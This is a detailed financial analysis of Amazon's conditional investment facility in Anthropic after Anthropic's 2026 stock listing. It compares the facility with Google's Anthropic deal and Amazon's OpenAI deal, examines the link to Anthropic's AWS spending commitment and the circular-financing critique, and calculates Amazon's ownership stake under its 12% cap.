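The deadline should matter more as it gets closer. In early 2029, Anthropic will have to draw whatever money is available or lose it. A delay by Amazon would also do more damage then. If a delivery slips from April to June 2029, Anthropic would get the chips two months late and lose the money tied to them, unless the contract allows for delays.

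### Has Anthropic drawn anything?

Anthropic probably didn't draw on the facility before it listed. A draw before the listing would have produced new convertible notes, and Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding at the end of September. The remaining notes had a principal of $6.2 billion, less than the $8 billion that Amazon had lent by the end of 2025. A $5 billion draw would have raised the total to around $11 billion. The total could still include a draw of a few hundred million dollars, because Amazon hasn't disclosed exactly how much of the old debt had converted.

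Amazon recorded its Anthropic preferred stock at $92.5 billion at the end of both June and September, with an adjustment of only $39 million in between. So it almost certainly bought no more preferred stock in the third quarter, and $18 billion remains the best figure for what it has paid.

The lack of draws doesn't show that Amazon missed its milestones. It may have reached several of them while Anthropic, which had just raised $65 billion, chose not to draw. Drawing in the summer would have meant issuing more notes a few months before a listing at a higher valuation. Depending on the conversion price, waiting could have been cheaper.

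No draw has become public since the listing either, but only a few weeks have passed. The next full account should be Amazon's 2026 annual report, which the company normally files in early February.

### Did Amazon buy more shares at the listing?

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N stock privately, alongside the public offering. The buyers were seven technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), and the sale depended on the offering going through. A private placement suits a large partner because it can buy a block of nonvoting shares directly from the company.

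Amazon's participation is unconfirmed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026) names Google and Nvidia as buyers and describes the rest only as "five other technology giants". Amazon could be one of the five, but the omission of its name is slight evidence that it stayed out, because it was one of Anthropic's best-known backers and a journalist naming only two buyers would probably have included it.

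The terms of Amazon's existing deal are a better reason to doubt that it took part. Amazon had already used up its option to join funding rounds, so the April agreement, as Amazon describes it, gave it no further right to buy. Any shares it bought would also have counted toward the ownership cap. Amazon still held notes that convert at a few dollars a share and needed room under the cap to convert them, so it had little reason to use that room for shares at $83.

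If Amazon did buy, the purchase was probably on top of the $33 billion, because Amazon describes only two ways of using up the facility: draws by Anthropic and the option.

### The terms so far

The table lists the terms of the facility as of early December 2026.

| Term | What is known | Source | Withheld or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $20 billion at first, $15 billion since the Series H purchase | Amazon, AllMind | Which milestones lost the $5 billion |
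| Condition | Amazon delivers computing capacity under the cloud contract | Amazon | The capacity units, which Anthropic blacked out |
| Who calls for the money | Anthropic, at its discretion | Amazon | Whether a draw has a minimum size or notice period |
| Amazon's duty to pay | Implied by the wording, once a milestone has released the money | Amazon | Any grounds for refusing |
| What Amazon receives | Convertible notes before a liquidity event, common stock after it, within the ownership cap | Amazon, AllMind | The class of stock, and what happens when the cap is full |
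| Price | No price or formula for draws in Amazon's summary | Amazon, Rijo | Several conversion prices, which Anthropic blacked out |
| Amazon's own option | Up to $5 billion in later funding rounds, all of it used for Series H | AllMind | Why Anthropic called the money "previously committed" |
| Expiry | 30 months after a liquidity event, so 19 or 20 May 2029 if the listing counts | Amazon, Anthropic | The full definition of a liquidity event |
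| Draws | Probably none by 30 September 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors | Which milestones Amazon has reached, and any draws since the listing |

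## How do the conditions compare with those of similar deals?

In two other AI investments from early 2026, as in Amazon's deal with Anthropic, the investor paid some money at once and held back a larger amount. Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon up to $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The conditions are quite different. Amazon pays Anthropic the rest as Amazon delivers computing capacity, while Google's money depends largely on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon had to finish paying OpenAI when OpenAI reached a secret milestone or listed on a US stock market, but could pay sooner.

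| | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic | Amazon in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Paid at once | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion, due on 31 March |
| Held back | up to $20 billion | up to $30 billion | $35 billion |
| Condition | Amazon delivers capacity, except for $5 billion that Amazon could invest in later funding rounds | Operational and financial milestones, including revenue targets | An undisclosed milestone or a US listing, unless Amazon chose to buy sooner |
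| Security | Nonvoting preferred stock, then notes or common stock | Notes or equity, including Class N stock at the listing | Series C preferred stock, or common stock after a listing |
| Price of the part held back | Series H price for $5 billion, undisclosed for the rest | Listing price for up to $10 billion, undisclosed for the rest | About $687.69 a share |
| Deadline | May 2029 | 2030 | 31 December 2028 |
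| Paid so far | $10 billion by 30 September | Probably about $30 billion | All $50 billion by early August |

Most of the OpenAI terms come from Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a form listed companies use to report major events between quarterly accounts, and from the contract attached to it. The headline amounts for Google come from Fortune, and much of the rest comes from the second-quarter accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026).

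### Google's $40 billion

Google paid roughly the same price as Amazon for its first shares under its own deal. PixelMind AI's *Google to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, gives a valuation of about $350 billion for the first $10 billion. If that is right, two of Anthropic's main cloud suppliers bought at February's price. Google also agreed to provide five gigawatts of capacity, which makes it more plausible that the cheap shares were partly a payment for computing. But Google and Anthropic had already signed a related agreement in March, so they may also have agreed on the price early.

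Rijo reports from the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus that Google can tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets, and that Anthropic blacked out the figures. Alphabet says its commitment depends on "operational and financial milestones through 2030", so revenue is probably not the only test. Alphabet identifies the recipient only as "a private company", but the commitment's size and date leave little doubt that it is Anthropic.

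At the end of June, Alphabet still had $20 billion to fund, $10 billion less than the amount held back in April. Google probably paid the difference in the Series H round. Anthropic counted $15 billion from hyperscalers in that round, and only $5 billion of it came from Amazon. The total cost of Alphabet's main group of private shareholdings also rose by $19.2 billion in the first half of the year, close to the $20 billion that two payments to Anthropic would have cost, although the total includes other companies. Alternatively, Alphabet may have left out $10 billion that Google could invest when Anthropic listed.

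EconoTimes reported in October that the March agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the listing price, and that any purchase would reduce the amount left under a linked financing agreement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign on 10 November that Google had used the option. Eight days later, EconoTimes reported a planned purchase of 135,135,135 shares at an assumed price of $74. At the final price of $83, $10 billion buys about 120.5 million shares.

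Google was among the named buyers in the private placement, so it has probably paid about $30 billion and has about $10 billion left to invest. If Alphabet's $20 billion excluded the listing option, Google has paid closer to $20 billion.

Anthropic and Google also planned for the possibility that the purchase would hit a limit on Google's ownership. EconoTimes explains that Google would then receive fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a "rollover note". Anthropic would get the same amount of cash either way. Amazon's facility may have a similar arrangement for draws that would take Amazon over its cap.

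Alphabet's accounts also indicate that Google will most likely pay close to the market price for its later instalments. Alphabet treats the $20 billion commitment as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on that of something else, in this case Anthropic's securities. If Google had been entitled to invest at a $350 billion valuation, the contract would have been a very valuable asset by the end of June, because Series H had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Alphabet instead recorded a liability of $457 million, about 2% of the commitment. Anthropic negotiated the Google and Amazon arrangements at about the same time, so this liability is also slight evidence that draws on Amazon's facility use a market price.

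### Amazon's $50 billion

When Amazon announced its OpenAI investment, it promised $15 billion first and another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". The announcement was about as vague as the one for Anthropic in April. But Amazon also published the contract for the $35 billion on the same day, with some passages blacked out.

In that contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a subsidiary of Amazon agreed to buy 50,895,254 shares for just under $35 billion. That works out at about $687.69 a share, the same as for the first $15 billion. The purchase could come about in any of these ways:

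- Amazon could buy some or all of the shares whenever it liked before a listing.
- If OpenAI reached the secret milestone, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of being notified.
- If OpenAI prepared to list in the United States, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares, normally about four weeks after OpenAI notified it.

Amazon blacked out the milestone. GeekWire reports that The Verge and others have speculated it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. The published parts of the contract neither support this nor rule it out.

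Amazon could also refuse to buy if OpenAI was insolvent, had agreed to sell itself or lacked certain regulatory approvals. Amazon blacked out two further conditions, which concern commercial agreements. The whole commitment would end if either company validly terminated a separate agreement to offer services built on OpenAI's models through AWS. In return, Amazon's parent company guaranteed the money, and OpenAI could ask a court to order the purchase.

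The OpenAI contract is a reasonable guide to the kind of terms Amazon may have left out of its short summary of the Anthropic facility, because Amazon signed that contract less than two months earlier.

By early August, Amazon had paid OpenAI the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had not gone public. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reports that Amazon paid the last $35 billion in two parts, $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June. He believes the payments were triggered by milestones and notes that Amazon didn't identify them.

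OpenAI may not have reached the milestone before Amazon paid. If it had, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares, so the smaller payment in the spring looks voluntary. However, the contract also allows a partial purchase if the law permits only part of the full purchase, which could explain the split instead. The larger payment may have been voluntary or compulsory. Either way, the payments are poor evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other particular goal.

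### What each kind of condition does

With a capacity condition, both companies lose out if Amazon delivers late, because Anthropic waits for the chips and the cash while Amazon waits for its cloud revenue. Both therefore have a reason to get the data centers running quickly. Anthropic also has a reason to make its software work well on Amazon's chips, since using Google's chips doesn't release any of Amazon's money. That reason is stronger if capacity counts as delivered only once Anthropic accepts it.

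An investor worried mainly about demand for Claude would prefer a revenue condition, because it lets Google wait for evidence that customers are paying before it invests more. Anthropic bears nearly all the risk of delay, since it doesn't receive the money when sales disappoint, which is also when other investors are likely to be hardest to find. Its commitment to spend $111.1 billion on Google's cloud makes this worse. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it must make up any shortfall in that spending. In a bad year, Anthropic could lose access to Google's investment and still owe Google for computing it didn't need.

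The targets may be easy to reach, even if they looked ambitious in March, because Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly. It was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Dina, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside the companies can check this while the targets are blacked out.

Revenue targets reward sales whether or not they make a profit. A company close to a target might offer large discounts to reach it, or push customers to sign before the end of a quarter. The definition of revenue also matters, because EconoTimes reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, and these providers deduct fees before passing the money on. Google runs one of the marketplaces, so it has some influence over how quickly Anthropic reaches the targets.

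Anthropic benefits from its two backers setting different conditions. If its sales stall in 2027 while Amazon keeps delivering chips, Anthropic can still draw on Amazon's facility, although Google's remaining money stays unavailable. If sales grow quickly but Amazon's chips are late, Google's money may arrive first. The protection is incomplete because a long enough delay at Amazon could leave Anthropic without the computing it needs to earn the revenue Google requires.

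A listing condition depends on a single event, so the investor pays either the full amount or nothing. If market conditions had kept OpenAI from listing by the end of 2028 and it had also missed its milestone, Amazon could have let the $35 billion commitment lapse. OpenAI bore that risk, which gave it an incentive to list before the deadline, perhaps even in a weak market.

Amazon took on a different risk by fixing the price. If OpenAI had listed at the equivalent of $500 a share, Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion for shares worth about $25.4 billion. At $1,000 a share, the same shares would have been worth about $50.9 billion. Amazon's right to buy early let it secure the shares before the obligation could lapse, but didn't remove the possible loss. Google's purchase at Anthropic's listing carried much less price risk, because Google had an option to buy and paid the same price as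 the public.

### Were Amazon's two deals "near-identical"?

The Next Web called Amazon's investment in OpenAI "near-identical" to the one in Anthropic, because both AI companies committed to spend about $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. That is a fair description of the business model. Both companies also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips, 2 gigawatts' worth for OpenAI and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. Amazon held back most of the money in both deals, 70% for OpenAI and 80% for Anthropic.

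The investment terms are much less alike. OpenAI's $35 billion had a published price and a fixed end date, but Anthropic's facility had neither when the companies announced it. A stock market listing would have obliged Amazon to pay OpenAI in full, whereas Anthropic's listing started a 30-month countdown to the end of the facility.

Amazon probably also has voting rights in OpenAI that it lacks in Anthropic. OpenAI has both a Series C and a Series C-NV preferred stock, and Amazon bought the Series C. "NV" presumably means nonvoting.

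The difference that has mattered most so far is that Amazon could choose to buy all $35 billion of its remaining OpenAI stock early, but has no such choice over the remaining $15 billion of its Anthropic investment. Amazon completed the OpenAI purchase within about five months of signing.

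## How is the investment tied to Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud?

The investment and the cloud contract are legally linked because Anthropic can draw most of Amazon's conditional money only as Amazon delivers computing capacity under the contract. The contract requires Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion on AWS over ten years, more than four times the $25 billion that Amazon offered to invest in April 2026. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier funds its own customer. That described Anthropic fairly in early 2025, but by autumn 2026 it was receiving far more money from its customers than from Amazon.

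### What Anthropic agreed to buy

In April the companies said Anthropic would spend "more than $100 billion" on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic's prospectus gives a more exact figure of at least $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. That averages at least $11 billion a year, although spending will probably start lower and rise as Amazon installs more chips.

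In return, Anthropic gets up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The agreement covers three generations of Amazon's AI chips, Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option to buy later ones. It also includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, so most of the 5 gigawatts would come later.

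The price per gigawatt may not be $22 billion, the result of dividing $110 billion by 5 gigawatts, because $110 billion is the minimum spending and 5 gigawatts is the maximum capacity. Anthropic could easily spend more than $110 billion if it uses all the capacity, or get less than 5 gigawatts for the minimum.

Anthropic has to pay Amazon, but it can still buy computing capacity elsewhere and does so on a large scale, although The Next Web wrote that the deal "locks" it into Trainium. When it announced its Series H round, Anthropic (2026) listed another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom and access to SpaceX's data centers, while still calling AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

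The contract is a large but not dominant part of AWS's business. Sean calculates that its $110 billion is about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered. The contract averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's current annual sales.

### What if Anthropic needs less, or Amazon delivers late?

Anthropic owes the minimum "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus terms quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If it has bought only $90 billion of services by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the other $20 billion, subject to adjustments and exceptions.

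Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports the same right, citing the amended prospectus of 10 November. Leaving would be drastic because, although Anthropic would no longer have to pay Amazon, it would lose its main source of computing.

Anthropic can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft, another of its cloud suppliers, hasn't delivered and keep the rest of that contract. According to Sean's summary, the Amazon contract gives Anthropic only the right to leave after a breach.

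Late delivery by Amazon would probably still reduce the minimum through the "adjustments and exceptions", since Anthropic could otherwise owe billions of dollars for chips that Amazon never installed.

It is still unknown whether the $110 billion can fall if a new generation of Trainium chips performs poorly. Amazon mentions performance obligations for its chips in its quarterly report, so Anthropic has some protection. Cloud contracts often deal with poor performance through credits or extra capacity, which would help Anthropic but not necessarily lower that amount.

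### Were the two agreements really separate?

The contract terms link most of the conditional money to Anthropic's cloud commitment. Amazon introduced the investment with the word "Separately", but the terms better fit The Next Web's headline, which said Amazon had secured the commitment "in return".

The clearest link is in the facility. Zinner reports that the remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion, each dependent on a capacity milestone in the companies' commercial agreements. Zinner writes that Anthropic has to meet the milestones, but Amazon, which signed the contract, describes them as its own deliveries. If the cloud contract ended in 2027, Amazon would deliver no more capacity under it, and Anthropic presumably couldn't draw any more of the money.

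A second link is the $6.2 billion of older notes that haven't converted into shares. Anthropic pays no interest on them. If they reach maturity, Amazon can ask for cash or use a set-off, which cancels what Anthropic owes on the notes against what Amazon owes Anthropic. For example, if Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on a note and Amazon owed Anthropic $1.5 billion under a commercial agreement, Amazon could cancel the note and pay only $500 million.

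The set-off is unlikely to matter much. The shares are worth many times the notes' conversion prices, so Amazon would have to be very pessimistic about Anthropic to want repayment rather than convert the notes. The set-off also applies only to money that Amazon owes Anthropic, and as Zinner describes it, it doesn't let Anthropic pay its AWS bill in shares.

"Separately" was more accurate for the $10 billion that Amazon has invested since April, because neither of its two payments depended on deliveries.

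The reported terms don't release Anthropic from its $110 billion spending commitment if Amazon fails to provide the money, so Anthropic seems to bear more of the risk of a dispute. Late chips would delay its funding, but its minimum spending might stay the same.

Outsiders can directly check only the financing contract. The exhibits Rijo lists include even two office leases, but no contract for AWS services, so the public has to rely on each company's description of that contract.

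### Money in and money out

The share of Anthropic's AWS spending that Amazon could be said to fund depends heavily on which payments and which years are compared.

| Amazon's money | Anthropic's minimum AWS spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion invested since April 2026 | $110 billion over ten years | 9% |
| $25 billion, the most it could invest under the April deal | $110 billion over ten years | 23% |
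| $33 billion, including the notes of 2023 to 2025 | $110 billion over ten years | 30% |
| $25 billion, the most it could invest under the April deal | about $33 billion by May 2029, at the average rate | 76% |

Amazon's $25 billion investment is usually compared with Anthropic's $110 billion in spending on Amazon's cloud. By that measure, the investment covers about 23% of the spending, and Anthropic has to find at least 77% elsewhere.

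This understates how dependent Anthropic could be in the early years. The facility closes in May 2029, so all of Amazon's money would arrive in the first three years of a ten-year contract. If Anthropic drew the full amount and spent at the average rate, Amazon's investment would equal about three-quarters of the minimum spending up to that point. Zinner reports that interest-free notes cover any amount that can't become shares, so the ownership cap needn't limit how much Anthropic draws.

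So far Anthropic has had little need of Amazon's money. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, Sean reports, $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The AWS minimum averages $2.75 billion a quarter, or about 16% of third-quarter revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the minimum for 12 years at that average rate. It raised $119.5 billion more in November, before expenses.

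The AWS minimum is about 12% of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed contracts for. Some of these contracts can end early, so Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. Sean puts the amount due in the twelve months after September at $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. If revenue stayed at that level, it would not quite cover these bills, let alone salaries and other expenses.

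### The case that the money goes in a circle

Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of Anthropic stock and Anthropic spends the money on AWS. Amazon gets its $10 billion back as revenue, and providing the service costs it less than that. Figures in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) imply that AWS kept about 39% of its sales as operating income in the third quarter. At that margin, the $10 billion of stock would end up costing Amazon about $6.1 billion. The margin on bulk sales of AI computing may well be lower, which would raise the cost.

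Patel (2023) made this argument in *Amazon Anthropic* a week after the first deal, suggesting that Amazon was probably paying in cloud credits and that its real outlay would be much smaller than the headline amount. Amazon's accounts describe the investment as convertible notes and do not confirm that it paid in credits. But Amazon's real outlay would also be smaller than the headline amount if it paid in cash, as long as Anthropic spent that cash on Amazon's cloud.

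The accounting also makes Amazon's free cash flow look better. Amazon calculates this figure by subtracting its spending on property and equipment from the cash its operations bring in, so buying Anthropic stock doesn't reduce it, but Anthropic's cloud payments increase it. Investors are watching the figure closely because it was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September.

The example assumes that Anthropic would not have spent the $10 billion on AWS without Amazon's help. If Anthropic would have bought the same capacity with other people's money, Amazon's investment didn't cause the sale. Most of the disagreement about circular financing is over whether the investment caused the spending.

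The critics had a good case in early 2025. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, so investors, of which Amazon was one of the largest, had to cover at least half of those costs. A year later, revenue was much larger and these costs had fallen to 55% of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion and finds that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Anthropic can therefore pay AWS without Amazon's investment.

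Customers have also paid Anthropic more in total than Amazon has invested. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, while Amazon had invested $18 billion in three years. Some of that revenue comes from Amazon itself, which uses Claude in its own products as well as selling it to cloud customers. The amount could matter, but it would have to be very large to change this comparison.

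Several of Anthropic's other investors are also its suppliers, which weakens the argument that other investors have put in more money than Amazon. Google had probably paid about $20 billion under its 2026 deal by October. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from the chip company Nvidia. With Amazon's $18 billion, that makes as much as $53 billion, or about 38% of the $141 billion, before counting Google's earlier investments. Most of the money still came from investors that have no chips or cloud services to sell Anthropic.

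### Gains on the shares

Amazon also profits if Anthropic's growth raises the value of Amazon's stake. Rijo points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft make money from their Anthropic shares, computing contracts and fees for selling Claude, while Anthropic has to pay the long-term bills. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026.

Critics worry that these profits reinforce each other. Amazon's capacity helps Anthropic grow, growth attracts new investors at a higher price, and the higher price makes Amazon's original investment look wise. Anthropic can then raise more money and sign larger cloud contracts. Even if each step is genuine, valuations and spending can still rise too high, because everyone involved is relying on the same forecast of demand for AI.

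But Amazon didn't set the prices behind those gains by itself. The first-quarter gain followed the Series G round, which outside investors funded before Amazon bought any of that stock. Since November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy or sell Anthropic shares. Those investors can misjudge the company's value, but they are risking their own money.

### Is anyone using the capacity?

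A circular deal does the most harm when the customer buys things it doesn't need. If Anthropic were renting chips only to please Amazon and leaving them idle, AWS would lose that revenue as soon as Amazon stopped investing.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. In April, it admitted that rapid growth had made Claude less reliable, especially at peak hours. A company with spare capacity would be unlikely to let service for its paying users get worse, or to buy expensive short-term capacity as Anthropic did in the autumn.

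Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, describes similar demand across AWS. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he told investors in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed new capacity. He was defending $220 billion of capital spending, so his word alone shouldn't be taken as proof of that demand. Anthropic's complaints about its own service are better evidence, because they were embarrassing to make.

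Anthropic could keep the chips busy and still lose money on them, because it also uses them for free users and for training new models, which may not earn back their cost. But if Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon could probably rent the chips to someone else while demand stays this strong.

### What happens in a downturn

The critics' remaining worry, about losses, is better founded. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Amazon could lose cloud revenue while its shares also fell. Anthropic might also draw on the facility then, in which case Amazon would be putting new money into a customer that was struggling to pay its bills.

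Central banks have begun to worry about this pattern across the industry. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, covers AI financing in general rather than Amazon's deal. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, quotes it describing that financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank put the exposure of six large technology companies, including Amazon, at just over $4 trillion. That total includes debts and commitments such as leases and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

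Borrowing could spread trouble beyond the technology companies. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Pension funds and insurers hold many such bonds.

Amazon could survive losing Anthropic's business, since Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the yearly commitment is only about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. The minimum is a much heavier burden for Anthropic, which has to pay it even in bad years.

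### Which figures would settle the argument?

The most useful comparison would be between what Anthropic pays AWS each year and what it draws from Amazon in the same year. If Anthropic pays AWS $12 billion in 2027, draws $10 billion from Amazon and has little other cash coming in, the critics are right that Amazon is funding its own sales. If it draws nothing, Amazon is not funding its own sales that year. The contract minimum isn't enough for this comparison, because actual spending may be well above it.

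Anthropic's cash flow from operations matters almost as much, since it excludes money raised from investors. As long as it stays positive, customers are covering the company's running costs, including the computing it rents for cash. Broadcom's notes complicate this slightly, because they cover rent on some of Anthropic's chips without a cash payment.

Two smaller numbers would help. The first is how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from Amazon's own use of Claude, which should be left out when counting customers' money. The second is how much Anthropic pays, if anything, for falling short of the AWS minimum. A large payment would mean Anthropic had promised to buy more computing than it could use.

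Anthropic's quarterly accounts will at least show its cash flow and its total computing costs. The latest change in those costs slightly supports the critics' view. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, computing and infrastructure costs rose by about 77% while revenue rose by about 47%, taking those costs from roughly 48% of revenue to 58%. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and new capacity often arrives before the customers who will pay for it. If the percentage keeps rising through 2027, Anthropic will again need investors' money to pay its suppliers.

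## How much of Anthropic does Amazon own, and what is it worth?

Amazon owns about 14.5% of Anthropic's stock. It also holds notes that could convert into another 1.55 billion shares, which would raise its stake to between 19% and 24%, depending on how many employee options and awards the share count includes. Amazon paid $18 billion for the stock and notes together. At $114.44 a share, the price on the morning of 4 December 2026, the stock was worth about $222 billion and the notes about $177 billion.

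### Why the published percentages differ

Press coverage gives Amazon's stake variously as 12%, 14.7% and nearly 20%.

The 12% figure is the ownership cap, not an estimate of what Amazon held. Rijo reported the cap in October from the contracts attached to Anthropic's first prospectus.

Anthropic projected the 14.7% stake in its amended prospectus of 17 November, as EconoTimes reported the next day. The figure covers only the stock Amazon would own immediately after the listing and assumed a price of $74 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, so the final prospectus puts the stake at 14.6%. The banks running the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which reduces Amazon's stake to 14.5%.

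The figure of nearly 20% dates from before Anthropic published a share count, when outsiders had to work from Amazon's accounts. INDmoney added the $92.5 billion of preferred stock and $97.9 billion of notes that Amazon reported for the end of June, then divided the total by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. The result was 19.7%, which INDmoney called an implied economic estimate. Fortune had reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens in early June.

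INDmoney's method mixes two share prices. Amazon valued the notes in its accounts at about $53 for each share they could convert into, while the $965 billion valuation came from a round priced at $58.90 a share (adjusted for the later split). Using $58.90 for both would have put Amazon's holding at about 21% of the company. Anthropic has issued many more shares since then, and the comparable figure is now 19.2%. INDmoney's estimate has held up well, partly by luck.

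### The share count

At the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon carried its notes at $146.2 billion, or about $79.44 a share, and its preferred stock at $92.5 billion, or about $56.40 a share. Dividing each total by its price per share gives about 1.84 billion shares for the notes and 1.64 billion for the preferred stock. Cape Fear Advisors presumably calculated those prices by dividing the same totals by share counts from the prospectus, so this isn't an independent check of the counts.

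The final prospectus has exact numbers, which Cape Fear Advisors set out on the day of the listing. All of the preferred stock and some of the notes became Class N common stock. The first row of the table is the total minus the second row.

| What Amazon has held since the listing | Shares |
|---|---|
| Class N stock that used to be preferred stock | 1,643,683,700 |
| Class N stock from notes that converted at the listing | 292,768,653 |
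| All Class N stock | 1,936,452,353 |
| Remaining notes, if they all converted | 1,547,676,309 |
| Stock and notes together | 3,484,128,662 |

Amazon did not invest more in Anthropic at the listing, so its total investment remains $18 billion. Earlier coverage left this open, but *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) names all seven buyers in the $26 billion private placement, and Amazon isn't among them.

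Amazon's percentage depends on which share count is used. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the placement, including 847 million in its Public Benefit Fund, held by a wholly owned subsidiary. Those 847 million shares legally exist, but Anthropic excludes them from the share count in its accounts because a company can't really own part of itself.

A wider count also includes the shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, mostly to employees and Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that these total 18.14 billion.

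| Amazon's holding | Total it is compared with | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stock only | 13.22 billion outstanding | 14.6% |
| Stock only | 13.37 billion, after the banks' extra purchase | 14.5% |
| Stock only | 12.37 billion, without the Public Benefit Fund | 15.7% |
| Stock only | 18.14 billion, every share that could exist | 10.7% |
| Stock and notes | 14.77 billion, outstanding plus Amazon's notes | 23.6% |
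| Stock and notes | 18.14 billion, every share that could exist | 19.2% |

The final prospectus also gives 23.6% as the stake Amazon would hold if there were no cap. Technopolis News reports 23.8%, which comes from the version filed two days earlier. Dividing 3.48 billion by 13.22 billion gives 26%, which is too high because converting the notes would also add new shares to the total.

Amazon owns 14.5% of Anthropic today. Its claim on Anthropic's value is probably a little above 19.2%, because some of the employee stock awards counted in that figure will lapse. The higher figure of 23.6% would be right only if Amazon converted everything and no employee ever exercised an option or received a promised share.

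### How can Amazon own 14.5% under a 12% cap?

The cap must use a bigger total than the number of shares outstanding. Otherwise Amazon would already be over it.

If Amazon converted as many notes at the listing as the cap allowed, its 1.936 billion shares are 12% of the total that the contract uses, which would be about 16.14 billion. That total lies between the 13.22 billion shares outstanding and the 18.14 billion that could exist. The closest match comes from excluding the shares that Amazon's remaining notes could convert into from the 18.14 billion. This leaves 16.59 billion shares, about 450 million too many, of which Amazon holds 11.7%.

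So the cap probably uses a diluted count that includes promised shares as well as existing ones, but leaves out notes that haven't converted. On a strictly fully diluted count, Amazon would hold only 10.7% and could have converted more. The contract may also treat some employee awards differently from the prospectus, which would explain the gap of 450 million.

A late change in the offering's size provides a second test of whether the cap was what stopped Amazon. Just before the listing, Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, and its total share count rose from about 13.09 billion to 13.22 billion. Amazon's planned holding rose at the same time, from 1.92 billion shares to 1.936 billion. That increase of roughly 16 million is about 12% of the increase in the total, as expected if Amazon was exactly at its limit and each new share raised that limit slightly.

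Google has its own cap of 14.99%. It held 13.4% of the outstanding shares after the listing, so it was below the cap even on the narrowest reading of the contract.

### What happens to the notes above the cap?

Notes stay as debt if converting them would take Amazon past the cap. The prospectus calls these rollover notes. At the end of each quarter, as many convert as the cap then allows.

The number of shares is almost certain to stay at 1.55 billion. The notes convert at the lowest of the offering price, a ten-day average of the market price, and about $3.37. Amazon would get extra shares only if Anthropic's stock fell below $3.37, a drop of about 97% from its level in early December.

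Amazon's first chance to convert more is 31 December 2026. The banks' purchase of 147 million shares should have made room for about 20 million of Amazon's shares, worth about $2.3 billion at $114.44 each. New shares for employees would make room for slightly more.

At this pace most of the notes will never convert. Each time Anthropic issues 100 shares to others, Amazon can convert notes into about 14 shares rather than 12, because its new shares also enlarge the total. For Amazon to convert all the notes into 1.55 billion shares, Anthropic would have to issue more than 11 billion shares to others, nearly as many as exist now.

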